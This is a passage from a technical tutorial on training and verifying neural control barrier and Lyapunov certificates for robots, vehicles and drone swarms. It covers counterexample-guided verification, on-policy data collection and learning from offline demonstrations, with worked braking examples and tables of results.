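2. Search the whole region for a state at which the Lyapunov conditions fail.
3. If the search finds such counterexamples, add them to the training set, retrain, and search again.
4. If an exhaustive search finds none, stop. The conditions hold throughout the region.

For a barrier function, the search looks for a state with h ≥ 0 at which no allowed control meets the certificate condition. The network trained only on speeds up to 4 m/s violates the condition in 5% of the vehicle's box, so 10,000 uniform samples would include about 500 violations and expose the error without a search. A search becomes worthwhile when violations occupy a small share s of the box, because uniform samples can then miss them all. N samples do so with probability (1 − s)ᴺ, which is 37% when s is 0.01% and N is 10,000.

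Chang and colleagues search with dReal, a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which determines whether a logical formula containing equations and inequalities has a solution. Here, a solution is a state where the conditions fail. The search excludes a tiny ball around the target, where rounding errors would cause trouble. If dReal finds that the formula has no solution, the conditions certainly hold throughout the region searched. Otherwise it returns a state that satisfies the formula or a slightly loosened version of it, so it can raise false alarms but cannot miss a violation. A false alarm does little harm because it only adds one more unlabelled state to the training set.

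Chang and colleagues used 500 samples each for a pendulum and a wheeled vehicle following a path, and 1,000 each for a hovering aircraft with six state variables and a two-link robot with four. Dawson and colleagues used 20 times as many samples for their pendulum, but they trained a different kind of certificate with a different loss, so the difference doesn't measure how many samples the search saves. In all four of Chang's problems, the search took less than 8% as long as the learning, and the proved regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. For the aircraft and the two-link robot, however, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so those two proofs apply only to the relaxed conditions.

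*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) later applied the alternation to barrier functions. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) replaced the SMT solver with mixed-integer optimisation. It used the counterexamples both to expand the training set and to take gradient steps that directly reduce the worst violation.

Not every search for counterexamples is exhaustive. The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), a method for systems whose dynamics vary with a parameter, generates adversarial samples and stores them. It ends when the violation rate has dropped below 1% and the store has not grown for 100 rounds. This is useful evidence about where the certificate works, but a proof requires a search that cannot miss a violation.

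### Why the training distribution drops out of a proof

If the certificate condition holds at every state in a region, the violation rate there is zero no matter how often the system visits each state. The ratio C and the total variation distance then no longer matter, and the cautious driver's data would be as acceptable as any other if training on them produced a certificate that passed verification. A bad choice of samples cannot make a proved certificate wrong, but it can still delay or prevent the proof, or leave a safe set so small that the filter intervenes constantly.

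The proof holds only while the system stays inside the verified region. Suppose a solver has verified the exact certificate for distances up to 40 m and speeds up to 8 m/s. At 30 m and 8 m/s, h is 14, and the filter with γ = 1 allows an acceleration of up to 1.5 m/s². The vehicle can then exceed 8 m/s and leave the verified region while h is still well above zero. Either a speed limiter must prevent this, or training must make h negative at the edges of the region where the vehicle could leave. Chang and colleagues deal with the same problem by claiming safety only for sets V ≤ c that lie entirely inside the verified region.

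The model must also be right, since a proof for the dry road does not carry over to the wet one.

### The size of networks that solvers can verify

In their 2022 survey, Dawson and colleagues reported that mixed-integer optimisation had exactly verified certificates with 16 neurons, and that SMT solvers had verified certificates with up to 30. The computation typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Grid checks are limited instead by the number of state variables. Richards and colleagues checked a network of 192 units this way in 2018, but for a system with only two state variables.

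Much of the progress since then comes from avoiding unnecessary computation. Many certificates are neural networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each. Most of the computation in verification goes to the pieces that the safety boundary crosses, so *SEEV* (2024) adds a training penalty that reduces their number, then enumerates the remaining ones efficiently. Systems with many state variables are still difficult to verify this way. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for a ReLU certificate to be valid, so the same algorithm can prove a certificate or refute it.

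Other methods replace exact calculation with guaranteed bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) encloses the nonlinear parts of the condition between linear upper and lower bounds. If the worst value the bounds allow satisfies the condition, so does the true value. In its experiments, this approach outperformed SMT-based tools and handled much larger networks, including ones with smooth activation functions.

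Bounds can also replace point samples during training. In *certified training*, the training data are small boxes of states, and the loss is an upper bound on the violation anywhere in each box. *Branch-and-bound* splits the boxes whose bounds remain too high. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane, with a controller that receives only sensor outputs. Verification was more than 11 times faster than with the previous best counterexample-guided method, and the proved region of attraction was 164 times larger.

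Another option is to divide the task. *Formally verifying deep reinforcement learning controllers* uses a sequence of certificates for a complex system, which makes each one easier to verify.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, verified certificates with 112 neurons, nearly four times the larger figure in the survey. The proof also covers the controller, a second network with 256 neurons for a pendulum and 40 for a spacecraft docking in two dimensions. Verified networks have grown a great deal since 2019, but the number of state variables in these examples has not. The pendulum has two and the spacecraft four, fewer than the six of Chang's aircraft.

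### Allowing for errors in the model

Wang and colleagues also weaken the assumption that the model is exactly right. Their function V serves as both Lyapunov and barrier certificate for a discrete-time system. It must be low at the starting states, high in the unsafe set, and fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches its goal. In the robust version, this decrease must hold at every state within a distance δ of the next state the model predicts. The proof then covers any modelling error that shifts the next state by no more than δ.

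With a time step of 0.05 seconds, a wet road that halves the vehicle's braking changes its speed at the next step by 0.05 m/s and its distance from the wall by about a millimetre. A robust certificate with δ = 0.05 would therefore cover this change, but the vehicle would have to keep at least its wet-road stopping distance from the wall, even on a dry road.

The training loop uses Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. Each round trains the networks until the loss on the samples is zero, runs the verifier, and adds random states near each counterexample, since they probably violate the condition too. When the researchers raised the weight on counterexamples from 100 to 1,000, the docking controller's success rate under the strongest perturbations fell from 45% to 23%, probably because the networks overfitted to the counterexamples.

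Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training for robustness. The first searches for the worst state within δ of the predicted one and trains on it. The other two use the Lipschitz constant L of V. If V falls by e at the predicted state, it also falls at every state less than e/L away. One method therefore requires V to fall by an extra Lδ, and the other caps L so that V changes more gradually.

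| Training method | Proved δ, pendulum | Proved δ, docking | Docking success, perturbations up to 0.03 | Docking success, perturbations up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 0.0042 | 0.0086 | 41% | 34% |
| Worst nearby state | 0.0081 | 0.0124 | 51% | 17% |
| Extra margin | 0.0062 | 0.0154 | 100% | 86% |
| Cap on L | 0.0072 | 0.0163 | 100% | 83% |

The proved values are averages over five runs, and the success rates over two trained models. Every method increased the proved δ, at best roughly doubling it. The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 4.6 times, comes from an earlier set of pendulum results in which the baseline did much worse. The tolerances are also small. The pendulum's best value, 0.0081, is about 0.6% of the range of each state variable.

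The pendulum results also show how conservative a Lipschitz argument can be. With the cap on L, the formula e/L guarantees a δ of only about 0.0012, whereas the verifier, which analyzes the network directly, proved 0.0072 on average.

The success rates come from simulations with adversarial perturbations, each chosen to make V as high as possible. The researchers also tried random perturbations of up to 0.05 at every step. With these, all four docking controllers reached the goal safely in every run. That includes the controller trained with no allowance for error, which failed in about two thirds of runs with adversarial perturbations of the same size.

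## What if samples come from running the learned controller?

Uniform sampling and exhaustive search both become impractical as the number of state variables grows, and a swarm of 1,000 drones with six variables each has 6,000. On-policy collection does not try to cover that space. It takes samples only from the states that the learned controller reaches, and it takes new ones whenever the controller changes:

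1. Put the system in a starting state, run the current controller and record the states.
2. Label the recorded states "safe" or "unsafe", and leave doubtful ones unlabelled.
3. Adjust the certificate and the controller by gradient descent on the loss over these states.
4. Return to step 1 with the new controller, and stop when the loss no longer falls.

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained groups of ground robots and drones this way. Each robot has its own barrier function, which takes the robot's state and those of nearby robots as inputs. During training, a robot follows its current controller with probability 0.95 and a random one with probability 0.05. The states go into a temporary dataset, and each update draws 128 of them at random. The updated controllers then generate a new dataset.

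Qin and colleagues avoid uniform sampling for a statistical reason. They prove a bound on the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate conditions, but the bound applies only if new trajectories come from the same distribution as the training ones. In use, the learned controller generates the trajectories, so it must generate the training trajectories too. Once the loop of collecting samples and retraining converges, the controller that generated the latest samples is nearly the same as the one trained on them, and they call the remaining shift "almost negligible". They do not prove that the loop converges. If it does, the samples match the states that the controller reaches in the training environment, which may have fewer robots than the place of use, or different obstacles.

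### Which controller drives during training

An untrained network gives almost arbitrary commands, so its first runs contain few states that matter later. Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, therefore introduce the learned controller gradually. Their method, GCBF (the predecessor of GCBF+, labeled GCBFv0 in the GCBF+ tests), runs the learned controller with probability 1 − ε and the nominal controller with probability ε, and ε falls linearly from 1 to 0 during training.

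They use the schedule to avoid the low-quality data that the learned controller would produce at the beginning, and to make the training states match those the controller reaches in use by the time it runs alone at the end.

The second reason holds only approximately. In use, a GCBF robot follows the nominal controller as long as the nominal command meets the learned certificate condition, and switches to the learned controller when it does not. At the end of training, the learned controller controls the robot all the time. A deployed robot can therefore approach another under nominal control, at speeds and angles that the learned controller would have avoided earlier. GCBF+ removes this gap by using a single controller for both reaching the goal and avoiding collisions.

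How often the random draw happens also matters. Suppose ε is 0.5 and a new draw happens at every time step of 0.03 seconds. The learned controller then has about a 0.1% chance of keeping control for any given ten steps, so the nominal controller interrupts most of the learned controller's mistakes before they have consequences. With one draw per run, the learned controller keeps control throughout half of the runs, and those runs include the full consequences of its mistakes.

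### Labels from simulated look-ahead

Qin and colleagues penalise a negative h only at the states where the robots are allowed to start. GCBF labels two robots of radius r unsafe when their centres are less than 2r apart and safe when they are more than 4r apart, and it leaves the states in between unlabelled. As with the vehicle and the wall, no fixed distance suits every speed.

In GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues simulate the controller from the previous training iteration and label the states along its trajectory. They label a state "unsafe" if it is in collision and "safe" if it and the next T states are all free of collisions. They leave the rest unlabelled. Because the same simulation supplies both the samples and the labels, checking the next T states takes little extra computation.

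The method can go wrong in two ways, and the vehicle heading for the wall shows both. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², so at 4 m/s the state 6 m from the wall is safe and the state 3 m from the wall is doomed.

| State | Policy brakes at | Look-ahead | Result of the run | Label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m, 4 m/s | 2 m/s² | 3 s | Stops 2 m from the wall | Safe | Safe |
| 6 m, 4 m/s | 1 m/s² | 3 s | Hits the wall after 2 s | None | Safe |
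| 3 m, 4 m/s | 2 m/s² | 3 s | Hits the wall after 1 s | None | Doomed |
| 3 m, 4 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | Is 1.25 m from the wall at 3 m/s | Safe | Doomed |

In the second row, a weak policy makes a safe state look unsafe. A scheme with only two labels would label the state "unsafe" and lower h there. GCBF+ leaves it unlabeled, which does less harm, but nothing then raises h there, and the certificate may end up too cautious. A better policy in a later round can correct this, as long as the vehicle still visits the state. If training against the cautious certificate has meanwhile made the controller slow down well before 6 m, the runs may never include that state again.

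In the last row, a short horizon makes a doomed state look safe. A better policy cannot correct this error, because the vehicle already brakes as hard as it can. This is also the more harmful of the two errors, since no valid barrier function can be positive at a doomed state. The horizon has to be at least as long as the vehicle's stopping time, which at 4 m/s is 2 seconds under full braking and 4 seconds under the weak policy.

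Zhang and colleagues used a horizon of 32 steps for all robots except those whose velocity the controller sets directly, which need only one step. They then varied the horizon for robots with controlled acceleration, whose time step is 0.03 seconds. The safety rate fell at 4 steps, or 0.12 seconds, but hardly changed between 8 and 32 steps. At 64 steps, all robots stayed safe and 98% reached their goals, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more cautious labels that need longer training. They call the fall at short horizons large in one passage and the overall sensitivity mild in another. The range that worked depends on how quickly these robots can stop, so a faster or heavier system would need its own test.

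### What the swarm experiments measured

All three methods were trained on a handful of robots and tested on more than a thousand. This is possible because each robot responds only to its neighbours, so the same network can run on any number of robots.

| | Qin and colleagues | GCBF | GCBF+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in training | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Most robots in a test | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Meaning of "safety rate" | Share of time that robots spend out of danger | Share of robots that never collide | Share of robots that never collide |
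| Result with over 1,000 robots | Over 99% safety rate for drones | 50% to 100% of robots safe and at their goals | Over 80% safety rate |

The safety rates are not comparable. With 1,024 drones in a simulated maze, Qin and colleagues report a rate of 99.56%, which means that four or five drones are too close to another one at an average moment. Many more than five could be in danger at some point during a run. The 99.56% rate was also measured with the drones' commands being corrected during use. Without that correction, the rate is 97.41%, or about 27 drones in danger at an average moment.

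Most tests with more robots also changed what each robot encountered. In one set of GCBF tests, the arena grew with the number of robots, so the density stayed the same but the journeys became longer, and success rates fell for the ground robots. When Zhang and colleagues also limited each journey to 4 units of length, at least 97.1% of the robots in every environment reached their goals without a collision. Longer journeys mean more encounters and more chances to collide, even if each encounter is as safe as in training, so the fall in success does not show that the encounters were unfamiliar.

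The GCBF+ tests did produce unfamiliar encounters. Training used 8 robots in a square with sides of 4 units, while one of the hardest tests used 1,024 in a square with sides of 8, which is 32 times the density. Each robot senses others within 0.5 units. If the robots in that test are spread evenly, each has about 12 neighbours within range, while a robot in training could never have more than 7. On-policy collection matched the samples to the training arena, so the results in the denser arena depend on how well the network generalises.

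These comparisons do not measure the benefit of on-policy collection itself. Qin and colleagues tested their method with and without the correction during use. The GCBF ablations varied the sensing radius, the same kind of correction and the constant in the certificate condition. The GCBF+ sensitivity tests varied that constant and the labelling horizon. Measuring the benefit of on-policy collection would require training the same networks with the same labels and loss, once on data from their own runs and once on uniform samples or runs of the nominal controller.

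The large improvement from GCBF to GCBF+ cannot fill this gap, because both methods collect data on-policy. Success rose from under 10% to over 55% with nonlinear dynamics, and from about 20% to over 95% in crowded two-dimensional arenas with obstacles. GCBF+ changed the labels, accounted for control limits, and replaced switching between controllers with a single controller, trained to imitate the output of a safety filter instead of the nominal controller. For the comparison, Zhang and colleagues also turned off the correction that GCBF applies during use, because it needs communication between robots and does not work when the controls are limited.

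The robot-arm experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer because it varied which policy controlled the arm during training, but it did not compare on-policy collection with uniform sampling.

### Certificates from the runs of a given policy

A look-ahead label records only whether a run ended badly. So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, record how close it came to danger, and so need no labels at all. They start from a given policy π, such as an existing nominal controller. Let m(x) be a margin that is at least 0 outside the unsafe set and negative inside it. With the sign used here, their certificate is

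h(x) = the lowest value of m at any time from now on, if π starts at x.

For the vehicle, m is the distance d. If π brakes fully, the vehicle comes closest to the wall when it stops, so h = d − v²/4, which is the exact certificate. If π brakes at only 1 m/s², h = d − v²/2. This function is too cautious but still valid, because the vehicle can stop before the wall from every state it classifies as safe.

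So and colleagues prove that this works for any policy. As a run continues, the lowest margin still to come never falls, because the remaining future only gets shorter. Following π therefore gives dh/dt ≥ 0. The certificate condition permits a negative rate wherever h is above 0, so at least one allowed control, π's own, always meets it. The safety filter can then protect any other nominal controller, and the set it keeps safe is at least as large as the set that π kept safe. The theorem does not guarantee that this set is large. A policy that never brakes yields a barrier function that is negative at every state where the vehicle moves towards the wall, so it certifies none of those states.

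The definition covers an infinite future, but a simulation has to end. The training target therefore combines the recorded part of the run with the network's own estimate for the rest:

target for h at the first state = the smaller of (lowest margin recorded, network output at the last state).

From 6 m and 4 m/s, one second of full braking takes the vehicle to 3 m and 2 m/s. The lowest recorded distance is 3, and the correct output at the last state is 3 − 2²/4 = 2, so the target is 2, which is the exact value. The same rule removes the horizon error in the table above. From 3 m and 4 m/s, half a second of braking ends at 1.25 m and 3 m/s, where the correct output is −1, so the target is −1 even though the recorded run contains no collision.

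This depends on the network being right at the last state, and an error there spreads to earlier ones. In the extreme case, a network that outputs the same very low number everywhere reproduces all its own targets and has zero loss. To prevent this, So and colleagues use a discount, which gives more weight to the margin in the near future, and reduce it to zero as training progresses.

To improve a weak policy, So and colleagues treat the filtered controller as a new policy, run it, train a new certificate on its runs, and repeat. This is an on-policy loop with a complete training phase in each round. In the vehicle example, the first policy brakes at 1 m/s². Starting 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s, the vehicle hits it at 2 m/s. The resulting h is −2 at that starting state, so a filter with γ = 1 per second has to raise it and initially brakes at 1.5 m/s². The vehicle now hits the wall at about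 0.5 m/s, which is slower but still not safe. This fits the theory, which guarantees that the safe set will not shrink but not that it will grow, although So and colleagues expect growth and then observe it.

They used at most three rounds on each system. On the simplest, a point mass with limited acceleration, two rounds produced a certificate that covered almost the entire true safe set. Another problem, with 12 state variables, required two drones to stay in contact while avoiding a moving obstacle. The original policy ignored all the constraints, but two rounds brought the share of unsafe starting states close to zero, 90% lower than with the next best method. On a simulated F-16 with 16 state variables, the filter had to stop a controller designed to dive at the ground, and it succeeded from a much larger region than the alternatives.

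The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. The baseline, a standard neural certificate, needs a set of states labelled safe, and So and colleagues gave it only a set around the equilibrium. They note that too small a set makes the certificate overly cautious. They also did not verify the trained networks, so the theorem applies to the exact h, not to the networks' approximation of it.

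Runs of π can also miss states that a different nominal controller reaches under the filter. The starting states must then cover those regions, or later rounds of data collection must include them.

### What the loop costs

Computing time is a minor concern when a fast simulator exists. On the same type of desktop computer, GCBF trained in about one hour and GCBF+ in about three. Qin and colleagues' method uses known dynamics to calculate how a change in the controller affects the loss. They had to give the model-free reinforcement-learning methods in their comparison 1,000 times as many samples.

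Poor early data can waste the first rounds. The ε schedule addresses this, as does the controller design in both GCBF methods, which adds a learned correction to the nominal command. If the untrained network's outputs are small, the robots initially behave much like the nominal controller. Early mistakes still have some value because they supply close approaches and collisions that a good controller no longer produces.

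When near-collision states disappear from the data, the certificate forgets them. Suppose each round records 10,000 states. In the first round, 500 are close to a collision, and that number halves every round as the controller improves, so the tenth round contains one. A loop that trains only on the latest round has almost no samples near the boundary, and later updates can move the boundary without increasing the loss. The controller may then come closer to collisions again, producing new collisions and new data, so the loop swings back and forth instead of settling. If the loop keeps the data from every round, the tenth update still has about 1,000 near-collision states, although they make up only 1% of the data.

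Another problem is that some labels in old data become stale. Suppose the loop recorded the state at 6 m and 4 m/s while the controller braked at 1 m/s². After the controller learns to brake fully, the state remains unlabelled in the archive unless someone simulates it again. A correct "safe" label stays valid when the controller changes, because one controller has already stopped the vehicle in time from that state. In a swarm, even a "safe" label can become stale, because the outcome also depended on the neighbours, whose controller has changed too.

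Recorded rates of change become outdated in the same way, because each depends on the control applied at the time. If the dynamics are known, the training code can recalculate them for the new controller.

The controller's mistakes make the data useful, but on hardware they can destroy the robot. GCBF+ and the method of So and colleagues were therefore both trained in simulation before being used to fly real drones. Six small drones using GCBF+ exchanged places 32 times without a collision, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 9% per exchange. The training samples match the states the controller reaches in the simulator, but distribution shift returns if the simulator's model is wrong. So and colleagues name the need for an accurate model as a limitation of their method.

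### Correcting the model between runs

*Episodic learning* collects data on the real system to correct such a model. Taylor and colleagues keep a hand-written h, as described earlier, and learn only the error in its predicted rate of change. When the control enters the dynamics linearly, the true rate is

dh/dt = (rate predicted by the model) + b(x) + a(x)·u,

where b is the part of the error that does not depend on the control and a is the part that grows with it. During each run, they record the states and commands, calculate h at each moment, and estimate its rate of change from successive values. Two networks then learn a and b from all the runs so far. They have to explain a single number per moment, however many state variables the system has.

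The vehicle example shows why alternating between runs and corrections helps. Suppose the engineers use the cautious function h = d − v²/2, and the brakes deliver only three quarters of the commanded deceleration. At 8 m and 4 m/s, h is 0 and must not fall. The model predicts that a command of −1 m/s² will hold it constant, but in the first run h falls by 1 per second.

That single observation cannot separate a from b. If training assigns the whole error to b, the new filter commands −1.25 m/s², and h still falls by 0.25 per second. In this second run the error is −1.25 at a command of −1.25, and in the first it was −1 at a command of −1, so the error is proportional to the command, with b = 0 and a = 1. The third filter commands −1.33 m/s² and holds h constant. More data from the first controller would not have shown this, because that controller always gives the same command at the same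 state.

The correction works only if the hand-written h is also valid for the real system, which Taylor and colleagues state as an assumption. It is valid in the example because the weakened brakes can still deliver 1.5 m/s² and h relies on only 1 m/s². It would be invalid if the engineers had used the exact dry-road function, h = d − v²/4, and the road were wet. At 4 m from the wall and 4 m/s, h would then fall by at least 2 per second whatever the filter commanded, and further runs would only measure that rate more accurately.

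Taylor and colleagues tested the method on a Segway with four state variables. In simulation, they changed its mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% while the filter still used the original values. They report that repeated runs and corrections led to safe behaviour in simulation and on a real Segway, although the early runs still used an inaccurate filter.

Some modelling error always remains, and the 2020 follow-up by Taylor and colleagues relates its size to the loss of safety. Only the part that affects dh/dt counts, since errors in other directions do not change h. If that part never exceeds δ, the filter's condition guarantees only dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ. The right-hand side is zero at h = −δ/γ, so a system that starts in the safe set cannot take h below that value, provided that the filter also enforces its condition just outside the set and the controls are strong enough. With γ =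 1 per second and δ = 0.25 m/s, h never falls below −0.25 m. The engineers can therefore keep the vehicle off the wall by adding 0.25 m to the stopping distance in h, as long as the error bound also holds at the states the next controller reaches.

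## What can be learned from a fixed dataset?

On-policy collection needs a system that can fail safely during training, which usually means a simulator. Offline collection avoids this requirement by using a dataset recorded before training. It is sometimes the only option, because no available simulator reproduces how pedestrians react to a robot, or because failed trials would destroy hardware or injure people. Tabbara and Sibai (2025) add in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* that new runs may be unsafe because the half-trained filter would generate them. In other cases the data already exist. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* that almost every car manufacturer records its test data.

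The drawback of offline training is that it collects no new samples to correct the certificate's errors. In on-policy training, if the certificate rates a state as safer than it is, the controller eventually visits that state and records what happens.

### How a filter selects the certificate's errors

Suppose a controller compares ten possible controls by the learned h of the state each one leads to. All ten are equally safe, and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The highest of the ten outputs is then about 1.5 m too high on average, so when the controller chooses the control that looks safest, it also chooses the largest overestimate. If the dataset contains only two of the ten controls, the network is probably accurate for those two, and the largest overestimate is usually for a control that is not in the dataset.

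A safety filter also exploits such errors, as described earlier. Training can make the problem worse because some methods compute a state's target from the next state that looks best, which copies any overestimate back to earlier states. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns controllers from fixed recordings, has the same problem, and two of the three recent methods below use remedies from it.

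### Certificates from expert demonstrations

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn a CBF from safe runs by an expert, recorded as pairs of a state and the control the expert applied there. The dynamics and the unsafe set are known, unlike in inverse constraint learning, which infers the unsafe set from the demonstrations. The method has three steps:

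1. Place a ball of radius ε around every recorded state. Together the balls form the region D that the data cover, which must not touch the unsafe set.
2. Surround D with a thin layer, draw states from it at random or on a grid, and label them "unsafe". These samples need no recorded control, so nobody has to drive there.
3. Find a smooth function h that satisfies

```
h(x) ≥ γ_safe                 at recorded states well inside D
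h(x) ≤ −γ_unsafe              at the samples in the layer
dh/dt + α(h(x)) ≥ γ_dyn       at every recorded state, under the expert's control
```

For a neural network, they replace the constraints with penalties much like those in the empirical certificate loss.

Many states in the layer are safe, so their labels are false. The labels are still useful because they make h negative all around the data, so the filter stops the system at the edge of the region the expert visited. For the cautious driver, who never came closer than 8 m at 4 m/s, the learned boundary at that speed would be at about 8 m. The certificate therefore excludes distances from 4 m to 8 m, even though they are also safe.

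The proof uses the same Lipschitz argument as a grid check, with recorded states as the grid points. Let L_h be the Lipschitz constant of h, and L_q that of the left-hand side of the third constraint. The constraints then hold between the samples as well if

- neighbouring samples in the layer are close enough that every state in it lies within less than γ_unsafe/L_h of one;
- ε is at most γ_safe/L_h, and also at most γ_dyn/L_q.

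These requirements conflict. h has to fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe between the data and the layer, and a steep fall means a large L_h, which requires denser samples. Robey and colleagues therefore require h to be positive only at recorded states that are at least (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h from the samples in the layer.

Under the third constraint, the expert's control has to turn the system back inward near the edge of D, so the demonstrations should show how to move away from danger. One suitable example is a driver braking to a stop 2 m from the wall. A recording that ends while the vehicle is still moving is unsuitable because the vehicle's next states lie in the layer, so h would have to fall from positive to negative along the run, which the constraint forbids. As an exception, states in a region need no "unsafe" label if every path from that region to danger leads through the certified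 set.

In their first experiment, Robey and colleagues verified every condition of the theorem for a system with two state variables. The region D was a ring with radii of about 0.13 and 0.47, and ε was 0.017. Based on area alone, covering that ring takes at least 720 recorded states. Covering a six-dimensional ball with the ring's outer radius would take at least 480 million. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states needed grows exponentially with dimension, but argue that experts keep to a small part of the state space.

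The second experiment had six state variables, the positions and headings of two aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One dataset came from running an automatic controller, which already used a hand-derived barrier function, from 400 random starting states. The other came from people steering both aircraft in a browser game. Both learned certificates kept the aircraft separated for every starting position tested, and at a greater distance than the hand-derived function did. The theorem's conditions were not verified for these networks, so the result is evidence from simulation, not a proof.

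Lindemann and colleagues extend the method to dynamics and camera measurements that are known only up to an error bound. The condition must then hold for every system the bounds allow. The vehicle's certificate would remain valid on a wet road if the bound on the dynamics included the loss of braking.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Recordings of a skilled expert contain few recoveries, as in the kart-racing game. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the expert's controls during the demonstration. The noise pushes the robot off course, and the expert has to bring it back.

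The noise should be about as large as the errors of the policy that the data will train. That policy does not exist yet, so they start with a guess, record some demonstrations and train a policy. They compare its controls with the expert's at the recorded states, adjust the noise to match the differences, and record more demonstrations. When they trained a simulated humanoid to walk, the noise lowered the expert's reward by 5% during collection, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert. In a grasping task with four human supervisors, noise improved performance by 62% on average over plain imitation. Adding noise brings no benefit if the policy can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data.

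Noise of this size may be too small for a safety filter, because the nominal controller can leave the recorded states without making any mistake. If noise raises the cautious driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s² for a full second, the vehicle gets only 0.25 m closer to the wall. The recordings would then reach 7.75 m from the wall instead of 8 m, while the true boundary is at 4 m.

### Spreading a few labels through the data

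Expert demonstrations are scarcer than recordings of ordinary driving. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) uses data from several mediocre controllers or from a person driving by hand, including runs that end in a collision.

States from successful runs count as safe and collision states as unsafe. The nine states before a collision remain unlabelled, because nobody knows when the collision became unavoidable. Suppose the vehicle holds 4 m/s until it is 3 m from the wall, then brakes fully and hits the wall one second later. With time steps of 0.15 seconds, the earliest of the nine states is 1.35 seconds before the collision, when the vehicle is 4.4 m from the wall. The vehicle could still have stopped from there but not from 3 m, so neither "safe" nor "unsafe" would be correct for all nine states.

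Three networks train together to fill in these labels. A *rejection model* gives each state two scores and treats it as familiar only if one exceeds 0.1 and the other exceeds 0.9. An *actor* looks for the control that leads to the highest h among familiar next states. The third network is the certificate h itself. After the first tenth of the training, the procedure also draws unlabelled states and handles each as follows:

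1. Let the actor choose a control, and use the dynamics to calculate the next state.
2. Label the original state "safe" if the next state is familiar and has h > 0. Otherwise label it "unsafe".
3. Update all three networks with the new labels included.

The certificate's loss has the same three terms as the empirical certificate loss, without weights or margins. The condition term applies only to safe samples and uses the actor's control instead of the recorded one. This makes mixed data usable. Standard training enforces the condition for every recorded control, even when a driver holds 4 m/s at 6 m from the wall and gentle braking would meet the condition. This distorts a correct certificate until holding speed also meets the condition.

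Training can also shrink h towards zero everywhere, which makes every penalty small without satisfying the conditions. Yu and colleagues counter this by dividing h by its average over a set of safe states during training.

In simulation, the standard method did worse when the data came from several controllers, while the new method tolerated the mixture. In the hardware test, a wheeled robot limited to 0.22 m/s had to cross a space with moving pedestrians. Its state had 11 variables, including each pedestrian's recent positions. The training data were 40 minutes of manual driving, about 15 from successful runs and 25 from failures.

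| Controller | Successful runs out of 30 | Smallest distance to a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 28 | 0.58 m |
| Standard neural CBF | 14 | 0.61 m |
| Potential field (obstacles repel the robot) | 24 | 0.67 m |
| ROS 1 navigation software | 24 | 0.70 m |
| ROS 2 navigation software | 26 | 0.68 m |

The new certificate had twice as many successes as the standard neural CBF, which is a clear improvement. It succeeded in two more runs than the ROS 2 software, a difference that could easily be chance. The distances come from successful runs only. In those runs, the robot passed closer to people with the new certificate than with any other controller.

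All of the new method's failures involved pedestrian movements that differed from the training data. The rejection model is an imperfect defence against this because it learns to separate safe states from unsafe ones rather than measure how far a state is from the data. It can therefore misclassify a state with high confidence when that state is far from any training sample.

### Lowering the values of unseen controls

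Tabbara and Sibai leave the labels alone and change the loss. Their *conservative CBF* adapts conservative Q-learning, an offline reinforcement-learning method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. They first train a model of the dynamics on the recordings. At each safe state they then draw random controls, predict the next state x′ for each, and add the penalty

w · average over safe samples of τ ln Σ exp(h(x′)/τ),

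where the sum runs over the sampled controls. For a small τ, the logarithm is close to the highest of the h values, so the penalty acts mainly on the next state that looks safest. With τ = 0.7 and values of 2, 1 and 0, the highest receives 77% of the downward push. At recorded safe states, the usual safe-sample term pushes h back up. Where there are no data, nothing opposes the penalty.

Conservative Q-learning also raises the value of the recorded action. Tabbara and Sibai block this effect so that only the ordinary certificate terms determine h at recorded states. When they did not block it, the collision rate in a camera-based task rose from 1.3% to 46.7%.

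For the camera task, they recorded 3,000 runs past a round obstacle, some safe and some not, and compressed each image to four numbers. The Swimmer and Hopper tasks use public recordings of simulated robots that must move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The baselines are a neural CBF trained without the penalty and an in-distribution barrier function, which labels unlikely next states "unsafe". The camera results in the table are averaged over two nominal controllers that imitate the recordings, and the other results are averaged over five controllers each.

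| | No filter | Neural CBF without penalty | In-distribution barrier function | Conservative CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera task, runs with a collision | 29% | 11% | 12% | 0% |
| Camera task, runs that reach the goal | 95% | 73% | 97% | 90% |
| Swimmer, unsafe steps per run | 30 | 47 | 102 | 12 |
| Hopper, unsafe steps per run | 15 | 8 | 45 | 6 |

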